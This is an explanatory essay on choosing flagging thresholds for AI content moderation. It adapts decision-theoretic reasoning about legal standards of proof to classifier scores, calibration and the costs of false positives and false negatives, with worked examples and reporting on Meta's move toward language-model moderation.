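# Setting thresholds for AI content moderation with the reasoning behind legal standards of proof

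## What a flagging threshold decides and who bears its mistakes

Content moderation is the enforcement of an online platform's rules about what people may post. On large platforms, software does much of this work. It scores each post by how likely it is to break a rule and flags every post whose score reaches a threshold the company has chosen. A flag classifies a post as breaking a rule, whatever the platform then does about it. A low threshold silences people who broke no rule, and a high one leaves abuse in place. Courts face the same problem when they decide how sure a judge or jury must be before finding against someone, and legal scholars have long argued about how to reason through it.

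Facebook took action on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, not counting spam and fake accounts, according to legal scholar Evelyn Douek's *Governing Online Speech* (2021). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, long combined AI detection with paid human moderators. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported that the company was testing tools built on large language models and would cut back on outside contractors. Language models have since replaced half of Meta's human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Meta wants AI to handle 90% of tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026.

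### From score to action

Someone might post that coming out to their parents was both the hardest and the most freeing thing they ever did. A matching tool, the simplest kind of automated check, compares the post with a database of material that moderators have already judged. Such tools catch exact copies but can miss altered ones. After the Christchurch massacre in 2019, users uploaded at least 800 visually distinct versions of the killer's video to Facebook, Douek notes. The coming-out post matches nothing, so it goes to a predictive tool, which assesses text that no moderator has seen before and gives this post a score of, say, 0.83. The system flags the post if the threshold is 0.80 but not if it is 0.90, in which case probably nobody at the company ever looks at it.

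When a post is flagged, the platform may remove it, cover it with a warning screen, label it, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. The person who wrote it can usually appeal, though not always to a human. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* describes a plan for people to keep a large role in account appeals, but *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that users could often contest a wrongful ban only through more AI.

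A threshold of 0.80 is hard to interpret without knowing where the scores come from. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort items into fixed categories, produces a score by default. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that is given the rule in words and returns a verdict. To get a score, an engineer can either read the probability the model assigned to the answer "flag" or prompt it to output a confidence score. Ideally the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of posts scored 0.8 break the rule.

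Language models' confidence scores often do not match their accuracy. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models and four "guards", models trained specifically to detect harmful content, on the same items, about half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Their stated confidence ratings, from one to ten, tracked accuracy better than their internal probabilities did, but a ten-point scale allows only ten thresholds. Engineers can also correct the probabilities by dividing the model's log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled examples, which cut the calibration error in Hu's test by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The constant was 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a raw score of 0.99 falls to about 0.85 for OLMo and about 0.62 for Llama. With a threshold of 0.80, a post with that raw score would be flagged under OLMo but not under Llama. The corrected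 scores hold only when about half the items are harmful, so a platform would have to fit the constant again on its own posts.

Thresholds can also be hard to adjust for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that one such guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so moving the threshold changes almost nothing. When limited to flagging 1% of harmless items, the guard kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones. A classifier that scored each item in a single pass gave usable intermediate values. The test included only one reasoning guard and covered chatbot prompts and replies, not social media posts. High accuracy doesn't guarantee reliable scores either. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two of the strongest classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave comparatively unreliable confidence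 estimates.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a platform scores 100,000 posts, of which 2,000 break a rule. The scores are well calibrated and the threshold is 0.8. The counts might come out like this:

| | Breaks the rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,100 | 97,900 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The 100 innocent posts the system flagged are false positives, and the 1,100 rule-breaking posts it missed are false negatives. Prevalence, the share of all posts that break the rule, is 2%. Precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rule, is 90%. Recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags, is only 45%. The false positive rate, the share of innocent posts that the system flags, is about 0.1%.

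People easily confuse precision, the share of flags that are correct, with the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that are flagged. When violations are rare, precision can be low even when the false positive rate is low. In Hu's test, Gemma-2-9B flagged 92.5% of the harmful items and 27% of the harmless ones. Since half the items were harmful, its precision was about 77%. If the same rates held on a platform where 2% of posts break the rule, precision would be between 6% and 7%, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. Gemma-2-9B is a small model from 2024 and platforms can do much better now, but the same arithmetic applies to any system that looks for something rare.

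Lowering the threshold in the table from 0.8 to 0.5 also flags the posts that score between those two numbers. If there are 1,200 such posts and their scores average 0.65, about 780 of them break the rule and 420 do not. False negatives then fall from 1,100 to 320, and false positives rise from 100 to 520. The platform cannot flag only the 780, because the system has nothing but the score to tell them apart from the 420. Meta moved in the opposite direction in January 2025, when it decided to require more confidence before removing posts. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying, "It means we're going to catch less bad stuff." He added that the company would also take down fewer innocent people's posts by accident. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Meta would also require more than one reviewer in more cases before removing a post.

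A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once, because its scores for innocent and rule-breaking posts overlap less. In Hu's test, Gemma-2-9B flagged 27% of harmless items, compared with 40% for Mistral-7B, and missed 7.5% of harmful ones, compared with 10%. Meta reports a similar gain for its newest systems, which it says make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) presents those figures alongside Meta employees' statements to the Guardian that the systems often remove posts they should not and handle nuance badly, particularly outside English. Both accounts may be right, since average performance can improve while performance in some languages is poor. Even with a better classifier, someone still has to choose a threshold.

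### The ladder of legal standards

Trials produce the same pair of mistakes, since a court can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. In *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, Ross (2024) compares this trade-off to a fisherman's choice of net. A fine mesh catches more of the snapper he can sell, but also more of the fish he does not want. A demanding standard of proof is like a coarse mesh, which lets more of both escape, so courts convict fewer innocent people but acquit more guilty ones.

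Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. A worker who sues an employer for failing to provide safety equipment has the burden of production, the duty to bring forward evidence, and the judge will dismiss the claim if there is none. The worker also has the burden of persuasion, and so loses if the evidence presented falls short of the standard of proof. That standard depends on the kind of decision. The usual ranking in American law has five standards, and British law has close counterparts to several of them.

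| Standard | What it requires | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific grounds for suspecting someone | A brief police stop |
| Probable cause | A fair probability of crime or evidence of it | An arrest or a search warrant |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | Most civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A high probability | Grave civil matters, such as ending a parent's rights |
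| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remaining | A criminal conviction |

"More likely than not" translates into a probability above 50%, but courts mostly refuse to give numbers for the other standards of proof. The US Supreme Court held in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that probable cause cannot be reduced to percentages. Ross notes that some scholars, and some surveys of judges, put "beyond reasonable doubt" at roughly 90%. An engineer configuring a moderation system cannot leave the threshold to conscience, as courts do, because the software needs a number.

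The usual defence of a high standard of proof in criminal trials comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Decision theorists can turn such a ratio into a required level of confidence, using a formula derived in the next section. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that Blackstone's ratio neglects the innocent people whom wrongly acquitted offenders go on to harm, and at one point he suggested a criminal standard of around 65%. Ross reports sharp criticism of Laudan's statistics and argues that courts should not set the standard by expected consequences at all. Laudan's objection is still hard to dismiss in moderation, because a false negative often has an identifiable victim, who may have to read the post.

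### Choosing which errors to prefer

Douek applied this way of thinking to platforms. She describes American free-speech law as judging one speaker and one utterance at a time, and as tolerating much harmful speech to avoid silencing protected speech. She argues that a large platform cannot work this way, because even moderators with unlimited time would make a very large number of mistakes over so many decisions. In her view, the choices that matter are made when people design the system, and they affect every post. Platforms and their critics should therefore ask what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. She points out that burdens of proof have always distributed error, and that no legal system guarantees an accurate decision.

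Douek's opening example is Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020. Within weeks, the company's automated systems were obstructing volunteers who sewed masks for medical staff, while scammers' mask ads kept running. The same rule produced both errors, and stricter or looser enforcement would only have reduced one by increasing the other. She gives spam filters as an example of a tradeoff people have accepted, since they regularly block legitimate mail but hardly anyone wants to do without them. Douek still thinks individual mistakes matter, and she wants platforms to disclose and defend their error rates and give people a reliable way to have mistakes corrected.

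Kate Klonick, another scholar of platform governance, worries that focusing on the whole system can crowd out attention to individual decisions. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a reply to a later article by Douek, she argues that individual decisions and users' procedural rights are essential parts of the system, and that treating the two approaches as opposed could undo protections that advocates fought for. The two positions are more compatible than the tone of the exchange suggests, because a platform learns its error rates largely by finding out which individual decisions were wrong, and appeals are one way to do that.

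Ananny (2019), in *Probably Speech, Maybe Free*, describes moderation as "a confluence of likelihoods". The outcome depends on whether a filter's score crosses a threshold, whether enough users report a post, and whether contractors apply the rules evenly. He asks who picks the numbers and who bears the remaining errors. When Facebook staff discussed banning the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones from Instagram, they noted that an account qualified for removal only if at least 30% of its content broke the rules at that moment, and that his did not. In another case, the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition tool, which wrongly matched 28 of them to people with arrest records. Amazon replied that the testers had used the default threshold of 80%, when police should use at least 95%. But Amazon had set that default itself, and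 nothing required police departments to change it.

### Where a flag differs from a verdict

The comparison with a trial has limits because a platform is a private company that applies its own rules and cannot imprison anyone. In Ross's account, part of the case for a very high criminal standard is fear of what a powerful state might do to the accused. That reason is weaker for platforms, but it still applies because the company writes the rules, holds the evidence and makes the decision.

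There is also no hearing before the system judges a post. The author doesn't yet know that anything is in question, and nobody argues the other side. If the platform removes the post at once, the author has to get the decision reversed, which in practice shifts the burden of persuasion onto the person who would have been the defendant in court. Platforms handle too many posts to hold a hearing for each one, but that volume also lets them, unlike courts, check samples of past decisions, estimate how often each kind of error occurs and change the threshold the next day.

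Finally, most moderation decisions are reversible. A platform can restore a post, but nobody can give back years in prison, which is a reason to accept a lower standard for a flag than for a conviction. There are serious exceptions. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman's 'digital memories'* describes an account deletion in which Meta's AI closed the case without letting the owner appeal. Timing also matters, because restoring a campaign's page after the vote does not give back the audience it lost. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reported that the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Florida Senate candidate all faced restrictions on Meta's platforms in the fall of 2026, and that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time.

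### Speakers and targets

In a criminal trial, the accused bears the harm of a wrongful conviction, while other people bear the harm of a wrongful acquittal. Moderation has a similar division. A false positive directly harms the speaker, the person who posted, while a false negative directly harms the target, the person or group that the post attacks or endangers. The same people can be both speakers and targets, so strict and lenient thresholds don't serve two separate groups.

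Imagine a minority whose members jokingly call one another by an old insult. They write 1,000 such posts, none of which breaks a rule. Outsiders write 1,000 posts attacking the group, mostly in polite language. A classifier that relies heavily on the insult flags 200 of the members' posts and only 300 of the attacks. The group suffers 200 false positives as speakers and 700 false negatives as targets. A higher threshold would spare some of the jokes and let more attacks through, and a lower one would do the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error, the platform needs a classifier that can tell the jokes from the attacks.

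Each failure occurred in Hu's test, though with different models and about different groups. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged the coming-out post. OLMo-2-7B passed a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Some targets get no protection at any threshold because the system never scores the posts that attack them. Ananny noted that in 2019 Facebook offered its interface in 111 languages but could detect hate speech in only 30.

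## Working out a threshold from the cost of each mistake

A platform can derive a threshold by judging how bad it is to flag an innocent post and how bad it is to miss one that breaks the rules. The legal scholar John Kaplan worked out the same method for juries in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) lists it among the papers that first applied decision theory to standards of proof.

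### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability that a post breaks a rule. If the system flags the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_FP, the cost of a false positive. If it leaves the post alone, it makes a mistake with probability p, at a cost of C_FN, the cost of a false negative. Multiplying each cost by its probability gives the expected cost, which is the average over many posts with the same p. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

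(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Dividing both sides by 1 − p and by C_FN gives

p / (1 − p) > C_FP / C_FN

The left side is the odds that the post breaks the rule, and the right side is the cost ratio. If one false positive is as bad as ten false negatives, the odds have to be better than ten to one. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false positive and a false negative are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, the cost ratio is 10 and the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. If a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive, the cost ratio is 1/3 and the threshold is 0.25.

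The formula can also be used to find the cost ratio that an existing threshold implies. A company that flags at a threshold t is acting as if the ratio were t / (1 − t), whether or not anyone there has thought about it. A threshold of 0.80 implies a ratio of 4, 0.90 implies 9, and 0.99 implies 99, so a small increase near the top of the scale greatly raises the implied ratio. If Amazon's face recognition percentages had been true probabilities, its default threshold of 80% would have implied that a false match was four times as bad as a missed one, and the 95% it recommended to police would have implied that it was nineteen times as bad.

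The rule works only if p is a real probability, so a platform has to correct an overconfident model's scores before comparing them with the threshold.

According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the rule also requires someone to put numbers on the harms and compare harms to different people, though it doesn't commit anyone to utilitarianism. In moderation, that means comparing a speaker's loss of a post with the distress of the person it targets. The numbers also depend on what happens after a flag, since a warning label harms the speaker less than a removal.

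### The Supreme Court's version

*In re Winship* (1970) concerned a twelve-year-old boy whom New York accused of stealing $112 from a pocketbook. The juvenile court judge thought it more likely than not that the boy had done it, but acknowledged that the evidence might not have met the criminal standard. He ruled against the boy, who faced up to six years in confinement. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the state had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. Similarly, when a post scores between two possible thresholds, the choice of threshold decides the outcome.

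Justice Harlan agreed with the result but wrote separately to explain why standards of proof differ. He reasoned that a court can only form a belief about what probably happened and will sometimes be wrong, so the choice of standard should "reflect an assessment of the comparative social disutility" of the two possible errors. In a lawsuit over money he saw the errors as equally serious, which is why "more likely than not" is enough. In a criminal case he thought it far worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. He gave no numbers, but he cited Kaplan's article, and his civil case matches a cost ratio of 1 and his criminal case a ratio well above 1.

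Nine years later the U.S. Supreme Court quoted Harlan in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), adding that a standard of proof helps "allocate the risk of error between the litigants". A mother had asked a Texas court to commit her son to a state mental hospital indefinitely, and the Texas Supreme Court had accepted "more likely than not" as the standard. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed the son's liberty against the state's interests and required clear and convincing evidence. If that standard means a probability of 75%, as some lawyers loosely assume, the implied cost ratio is 3.

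High stakes alone do not justify a high standard of proof. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), the law and economics scholar Louis Kaplow observes that a serious charge makes a false acquittal worse as well as a false conviction, and if both harms grow by the same factor, the threshold stays the same. Incitement to violence is serious, for example, but a platform can't decide from that alone whether to set a high or a low threshold for it. The platform has to know whether the seriousness adds more to the harm of missing a real call to violence or to the harm of wrongly labelling someone as having made one.

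### Counting the benefits of correct decisions

The derivation above gives costs only to mistakes. Correct decisions have value too: flagging an abusive post may reassure the target, and leaving a harmless one alone lets people talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry credits Lillquist (2002) and Laudan and Saunders (2009) with fuller analyses that count benefits as well as costs. In this version there are four outcomes to value, and each cost becomes a difference between two of them:

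C_FP = value of leaving an innocent post alone − value of flagging it

C_FN = value of flagging a rule-breaking post − value of leaving it alone

Suppose a platform assigns a value of 0 to leaving an innocent post alone, −10 to flagging one, and −1 to missing an abusive post. If it ignores the benefit of catching abuse, flagging an innocent post is 10 times as bad as missing an abusive one, and the threshold is 10/11, or 0.91. If it instead values flagging an abusive post at +4, the difference in value between the right and wrong decisions is still 10 for an innocent post but rises to 5 for an abusive one, so the threshold falls to 10/15, or 0.67.

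Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, object that the longer formula counts the same thing twice, because the cost of a false conviction is the lost benefit of a correct acquittal. They are right about the example if the −1 already compared the missed post with what would have happened had the system flagged it. If the −1 measured only the target's distress on reading the post, adding 4 counts a benefit that was not yet included.

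DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, gives a more technical reason for using differences. Scales of value, like the Celsius scale, have no natural zero, so calling one outcome ten times as bad as another is meaningless until we fix what each is being compared with. It is safest for a platform to define the cost of an error as the difference in value between the wrong decision and the right decision about the same post. The short formula is then correct because the costs already account for the benefits of deciding correctly.

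The gap also reveals cases where no threshold works. DeKay credits Kaplan with noticing that a penalty can be so harsh that a jury would do better to acquit even a guilty defendant. Similarly, if a platform's only response to a mild insult is to delete the author's account, acting on a correct flag may do more harm than ignoring the post. If it does, C_FN is negative and no score is high enough to justify deleting the account, so the platform needs a milder action.

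### One million posts

Suppose a platform scores a million posts, and to keep the arithmetic short its calibrated system uses only four scores.

| Score | Posts | Break the rule | Break no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,500 | 1,425 | 75 |
| 0.70 | 2,500 | 1,750 | 750 |
| 0.30 | 6,000 | 1,800 | 4,200 |
| 0.001 | 990,000 | 990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,965 | 994,035 |

A threshold of 0.91 flags only the top row, 0.5 flags the top two, and 0.25 flags the top three. The next table shows the mistakes at each threshold and their total cost, counting each false negative as 1. For example, at a cost ratio of 10, the 75 false positives and 4,540 false negatives at the 0.91 threshold have a total cost of 75 × 10 + 4,540 = 5,290.

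| Threshold | False positives | False negatives | Cost at ratio 10 | Cost at ratio 1 | Cost at ratio 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 75 | 4,540 | **5,290** | 4,615 | 4,565 |
| 0.5 | 825 | 2,790 | 11,040 | **3,615** | 3,065 |
| 0.25 | 5,025 | 990 | 51,240 | 6,015 | **2,665** |

In each column, the threshold with the lowest loss is the one the formula gives. The middle column is also a count of errors, because it weights both kinds of error equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a threshold of 0.5 gives the lowest expected number of errors however the scores are distributed, so it is the right choice for someone who wants as few errors as possible, regardless of kind.

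In this example, setting the threshold too low raises the total cost much more than setting it too high. A platform that judges the cost ratio to be 10 but flags at 0.25 incurs almost ten times the necessary cost, because it wrongly flags 4,200 posts from the third row. A platform that judges the ratio to be one third but flags at 0.91 incurs about 70% more than necessary.

People can agree on a threshold without agreeing on an exact cost ratio. Flagging only the top row has the lowest cost for any ratio between about 2.3 and 19, so someone who thinks a false positive is five times as bad as a false negative can agree on that policy with someone who thinks it is fifteen times as bad. Real systems usually produce many more distinct scores, which leaves less room for agreement, but the cost still changes slowly near the best threshold.

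The platform can't catch the 990 violations in the bottom row at any sensible threshold, so it would need a better classifier to find them. With the current one, it would have to flag every post, which makes sense only if one missed violation is at least 999 times as bad as one wrongly flagged post.

### A cost ratio is not an error ratio

With a cost ratio of 10, the threshold with the lowest total cost produces 4,540 false negatives and 75 false positives. That is about 60 false negatives for each false positive, which will look like a mistake to anyone who expected ten to one.

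The confusion goes back to Blackstone's saying that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Two earlier English jurists, John Fortescue and Matthew Hale, had used twenty and five instead of ten. Pi and colleagues point out that such a saying may describe how many errors of each kind a court should make, or it may mean that one false conviction is as bad as ten false acquittals. The second reading gives thresholds of about 0.95 for Fortescue's number, 0.91 for Blackstone's and 0.83 for Hale's. The first doesn't give a threshold unless we also know who is on trial and how good the evidence is.

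DeKay made this argument against the many scholars who had inferred a 91% standard of proof directly from Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio. He showed that a court that convicts only above 91% can end up with any ratio of errors, including more false convictions than false acquittals. The ratio depends on how well juries tell guilty defendants from innocent ones and on what share of defendants are guilty. The same is true of moderating posts. Suppose that 40,000 of the million posts score 0.95 and the other 960,000 score 0.001. The threshold of 0.91 now produces 2,000 false positives and 960 false negatives, or about two to one, even though the costs, threshold and calibration are the same as before.

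The cost ratio determines how many false negatives must be avoided to justify one more false positive among posts right at the threshold. Of eleven posts with a probability of 10/11, ten will break the rule on average and one will not. Flagging all eleven adds one false positive and avoids ten false negatives, which balance exactly at a cost ratio of 10. The error ratio, by contrast, counts every mistake in the system, including the 990 violations that scored 0.001, far below the threshold.

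Even specialists mix these quantities up. To defend the ten-to-one reading, Pi and colleagues imagine a prosecutor who charges 100 suspects, of whom 91 are guilty and 9 are innocent. All the guilty suspects plead guilty, and the courts convict all the innocent ones. They say this outcome satisfies the ten-to-one ratio, but 91 to 9 compares correct convictions with false ones, which measures precision. No guilty suspect goes free, so the only errors are the nine false convictions.

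Pi and colleagues also discuss Lillquist's invented pool of 100 defendants, in which a 70% standard produces 3 false convictions and more than 40 false acquittals, and a 90% standard produces 1 false conviction and 68 false acquittals. They find the pool implausible because more than half of the defendants whom jurors thought only 5% likely to be guilty were actually guilty. In classifier terms, the jurors were badly calibrated, and Pi and colleagues treat poor calibration as the reason a standard might miss its intended error ratio. But a standard can miss it even when calibration is perfect, as it is for the million posts, where the error ratio is 60 and the cost ratio is 10.

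A platform could force its error ratio to ten to one, but it would be worse off by its own standards. It would have to flag the whole top row and about 41% of the posts that scored 0.70, chosen at random. That gives about 382 false positives and 3,823 false negatives. At a cost ratio of 10, the total cost is about 7,650, which is 45% more than the 5,290 from following the formula. DeKay concluded that the problem is wanting a particular error ratio, and that there is nothing wrong with probability thresholds.

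Harlan has sometimes been blamed for this confusion because his sentence about social disutility also mentions how often each error occurs. DeKay defends him on the grounds that he claimed only that a lower standard of proof leads to fewer false acquittals for each false conviction, which is true. In the million-post example, the error ratio falls from about 60 to 3.4 and then to 0.2 as the threshold drops.

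### When people change what they post

So far we have taken the million posts as given and asked how best to sort them. For most of the law, Kaplow would instead judge a standard of proof by its effect on behaviour, because courts punish past acts mainly to influence what people do next. A lower standard makes punishment more likely for people who do harm, which deters some of them. It also makes punishment more likely for people who do nothing wrong, and some of them give up harmless activities to avoid that risk, which Kaplow calls chilling. One of his examples is doctors who avoid risky patients for fear of lawsuits.

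The people who change their behaviour are those whose gain from the act is about equal to the penalty they expect. At the best standard of proof, the harm avoided by deterring a few more harmful acts equals the value lost by deterring a few more harmless ones.

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, puts this in a form that allows a direct comparison with the simple formula. A likelihood ratio is the number of times more often a given piece of evidence turns up when the act was harmful than when it was harmless. Among the million posts, 29% of the rule-breaking ones score 0.70 but only 0.075% of the innocent ones do, so a score of 0.70 has a likelihood ratio of about 390. In these terms the simple formula is to flag a post when

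likelihood ratio > (innocent posts × Loss) / (rule-breaking posts × Gain)

Loss is the cost of stopping a harmless act and Gain is the net benefit of stopping a harmful one. With equal costs the right side is 994,035 / 5,965, or about 167, so a post that scores 0.70 passes. With a cost ratio of 10 it is about 1,670 and the post fails. Kaplow's rule for punishing past acts is

likelihood ratio > (Chilled × Loss) / (Deterred × Gain)

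Chilled and Deterred measure how strongly harmless and harmful behaviour respond to a higher risk of punishment. The numbers of innocent and rule-breaking posts no longer appear in the calculation. Two platforms with identical tables of scores could therefore need very different thresholds if their users react differently to that risk.

Kaplow concludes that the evidence should be very strong where a lot of harmless activity is easily chilled and the harmful acts do little damage or are hard to deter. Weak evidence can be enough where the harmful acts are extremely damaging, easily deterred and unlikely to be confused with anything useful. Heated political argument is probably closer to the first case. Someone with a mildly amusing remark about a politician gains little by posting it and will drop it if their account is at risk, while a committed harasser may carry on from a new account.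 Fraudulent advertising is closer to the second, since scammers want money and may leave when the ads stop paying. But honest small businesses can also be frightened off, as the volunteers who sewed masks in 2020 might have been.

A count of false positives misses self-censorship, because a system cannot flag a post that nobody wrote. The count can even rise when a higher threshold reduces self-censorship. Suppose satirists write 1,000 posts a day under a low threshold and the system wrongly flags 10% of them, or 100. The platform raises the threshold, the rate falls to 5%, and satirists who had stayed away return, bringing the total to 3,000 posts a day. The system now wrongly flags 150 posts a day, but 2,850 stay up, compared with 900 before. Kaplow describes the same effect in courts, where a stricter standard of proof can increase the number of mistaken findings of liability by encouraging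 more innocent conduct.

Precision can mislead in the same way. Kaplow imagines a legal system that deters all harmful acts and rarely makes mistakes. Everyone it punishes is innocent, because nobody commits harmful acts. In a second system, everyone does harm and courts punish people at random, so they never punish an innocent person. The share of punishments that are correct is zero in the first system and 100% in the second, even though the first is excellent and the second is useless. A moderation team that reports only precision could likewise look worse as abuse on its platform declines.

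In Kaplow's basic model, wrongdoers either commit the act or refrain, but people who write abuse can also reword it. Suppose the people who wrote 1,000 of the 1,425 violations that scored 0.95 learn to write in ways that score 0.30. The top row of the table now contains 425 violations and the same 75 innocent posts, so only 85% of its posts break the rule. A platform with a cost ratio of 10 would keep flagging them because the system still scores them 0.95, although 85% is below the 0.91 probability that ratio requires. Of the posts that score 0.30, 40% now break the rule. Even though the threshold and the software haven't changed, there are 1,000 more false negatives and the remaining flags are less reliable.

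Rewording may still do some good if the politer version hurts its target less or reaches fewer people. If it does neither, Deterred in Kaplow's formula is close to zero for people who reword their posts. Lowering the threshold to catch the reworded posts would also flag thousands of innocent ones with the same score. The platform would do better to retrain the classifier and recalibrate its scores.

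### Why removing a post is closer to the simple formula

Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct separately. When an agency licenses a driver, approves a drug or permits a merger, the possible harm has not happened yet. The agency's decision directly determines whether the activity goes ahead, so how people might have behaved in anticipation matters less. In the pure case, the rule Kaplow derives is to prohibit the activity when the odds that it is harmful exceed Loss divided by Gain. This is Kaplan's formula with different names for the costs.

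He compares these decisions to medical treatment. A doctor weighs how much treatment would help someone who has the disease against how much it would harm someone who doesn't, rather than asking only whether the patient is more than 50% likely to have it. It would be absurd to leave ten sick patients untreated to spare one healthy patient an operation. In one example, a patient has a one in five chance of being ill and the test is useless, but treatment does a hundred times more good to the sick than harm to the healthy. The formula puts the threshold at about 1%, so the doctor should treat. A moderator could use the same reasoning to hold back a post that may contain a child's home address at a fairly low score, since a short delay does little harm to an innocent speaker.

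Removing a post mostly works by preventing future harm. If the system acts before many people have seen the post, nearly all of the harm is still avoidable, so removal is like refusing a licence. Removal prevents much less if the post spread widely before it was flagged, and a penalty for the author then has to be justified mainly by deterrence. Suspending an account both prevents future harm and acts as a deterrent. Kaplow's example of a mixed case is taking away a drunk driver's licence, which keeps that driver off the road and warns others. For such cases, he compares the sum of the two kinds of benefit with the sum of the two kinds of cost.

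The same addition works for the million posts. Suppose a platform with a cost ratio of 1 is deciding whether to flag the 2,500 posts with a score of 0.70. Flagging them catches 1,750 violations and wrongly flags 750 innocent posts, so the simple formula gives a net benefit of 1,000 units. Now suppose the lower threshold also deters 500 more abusive posts and 2,000 innocent ones, each worth one unit. The benefits then total 2,250 units and the costs 2,750, so the platform should not flag the posts scoring 0.70. If the lower threshold instead deterred 2,000 abusive posts and 500 innocent ones, flagging would have a net benefit of 2,500 units, much more than the simple formula gives.

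### The missing numbers

The 500 and the 2,000 are invented, and a real platform would struggle to estimate the true figures. Kaplow admits that his method has the same problem in law, because there are many quantities to estimate, they vary widely between settings, and the evidence needed to estimate them is not readily available.

He replies that an easier method has no merit if it ignores what matters, since flipping a coin would be easiest of all. He also denies that the usual standards are much easier to apply. To find people liable only when they are more likely than not to have done harm, a court needs to know how often harmful and harmless acts come before it, and those frequencies depend on how people respond to the standard. He says the only extra information his method needs is the size of the harm, which courts often estimate anyway when they set damages.

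The reply is much stronger for courts than for platforms. A platform can sample posts at each score and find the share that break the rule without knowing why anyone wrote them. After changing the threshold, it can sample again and correct the scores for how speakers and abusers have responded. In a footnote, Kaplow allows that someone already using a threshold might check it against the cases that arrive, but he adds that this would not tell them where to move it if it were wrong. For the simple formula, a platform can usually use the new sample to work out where to move the threshold, because it can label posts on both sides of it, while a court rarely learns the truth about the cases it never hears.

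Repeated sampling keeps p accurate, but it cannot measure chilling. A platform can see whether people post less after a wrongful flag, but it cannot easily identify people who stayed silent after reading about someone else's suspension, or tell them apart from people who got bored and left. Comparing similar communities before and after a change in the threshold would give a rough estimate of chilling, if nothing else changed at the same time.

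With so little evidence available, the simple formula is a reasonable place to start, and Kaplow's theory is most useful for deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold from there. Evidence that ordinary users are avoiding a subject is a reason to raise the threshold for posts about it, even if nobody knows how many posts are missing. There is reason to lower the threshold for a kind of abuse if there is evidence that penalties stop it rather than just change its wording.

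## Weighing the harms for each kind of action

The threshold formula uses the harm from each kind of mistake, and that harm depends on what the platform does after a flag. A mistaken warning label may only annoy the speaker, while a mistaken report to the police can get someone jailed. A platform therefore has to estimate the harms separately for each action it might take.

### Listing who loses what

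A simple way to start is to pick one rule and one action, and ask what difference the action makes to everyone affected. For example, a platform might be considering removing a post that seems to threaten a local councillor.

| | Harm done if the post is a joke | Good done if the post is a real threat |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Loses the post and its audience, and may stop joking about politics | None |
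| Target | Loses a chance to answer a critic | Doesn't have to read the threat, and may feel safer staying in office |
| Bystanders | Miss a joke they would have enjoyed | Are less likely to join in, or to keep quiet out of fear |

The harms in the middle column add up to the total harm of a false positive, and those in the right-hand column add up to the total harm of a false negative. Some harms happen only occasionally, so the platform has to multiply them by their probability. Suppose reading a threat causes the councillor 1 unit of distress. If one missed threat in 10,000 leads to an attack that removal would have prevented, and the attack is as bad as 50,000 units of distress, the risk of an attack adds 5 units to the harm of every missed threat. If the rate is one in a million, it adds only 0.05. The platform therefore needs some idea of how often threats lead to violence to set this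 threshold well.

Wrongful actions also have rare but terrible outcomes. Someone who loses a new account by mistake can open another, but the woman who lost 20 years of memories cannot replace them. If 99 out of 100 wrongful closures each cause 10 units of harm and the hundredth causes 5,000, the average is about 60. A platform that used the typical harm of 10 instead of the average would close far too many accounts.

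Lost income is easier to estimate than distress. If a shop normally takes $300 a day through its page and gets the page back after 12 days, it has lost at most $3,600 in sales, and less if customers made some of those purchases later.

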